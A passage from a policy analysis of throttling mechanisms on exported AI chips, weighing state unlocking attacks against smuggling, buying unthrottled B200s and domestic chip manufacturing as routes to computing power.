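Relying on evidence alone is a serious problem in the first and last cases, because other governments would have little time to respond. In the second case, they would have time to negotiate or impose sanctions, and many of the chips would be out of date before the state unlocked them. A regulator worried about open defiance should therefore ask how long it takes to unlock a fleet once an attack is ready. Physical resistance and evidence also reinforce each other, since a state facing frequent inspections has to leave most of its chips alone until the last moment.

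### Other ways to get the same computing power

A state that wants more computing power can buy unthrottled chips instead of unlocking throttled ones. At the 2025 Chinese price of about $52,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy roughly 19,000 unthrottled B200s. If throttling had halved the chips' value, a $1 billion attack would have to unlock about 38,000 of them to gain as much, even if the work on each chip added nothing to the cost.

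Smuggling has also worked on a larger scale than any known attack on hardware. Tavenner puts the number of smuggled chips at more than 450,000, which is at least 45 times the 10,000 that Petrie treats as a large-scale unlocking. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) found that the export controls were difficult to target well. Throttles would deter smuggling only of the chips that have them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that factories keep adding to the stock of chips without such mechanisms while the mechanisms are in development.

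A state could instead make its own chips and leave out the throttle. How soon China could do this in large numbers is disputed. One assessment Ansari cites puts Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in key areas, while another describes domestic chips that approach recent Western designs. Ansari also expects the most secure mechanisms to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, the few companies that could now build them into most of the world's advanced chips may have a smaller share of the market.

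Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls lead the rival country to develop its own technology faster. A throttle on imported chips could have the same effect, because it makes domestic chips more valuable by comparison. Once unlocking throttled chips costs a state more than smuggling or making the same amount of computing power, strengthening the throttle further will not restrain that state.
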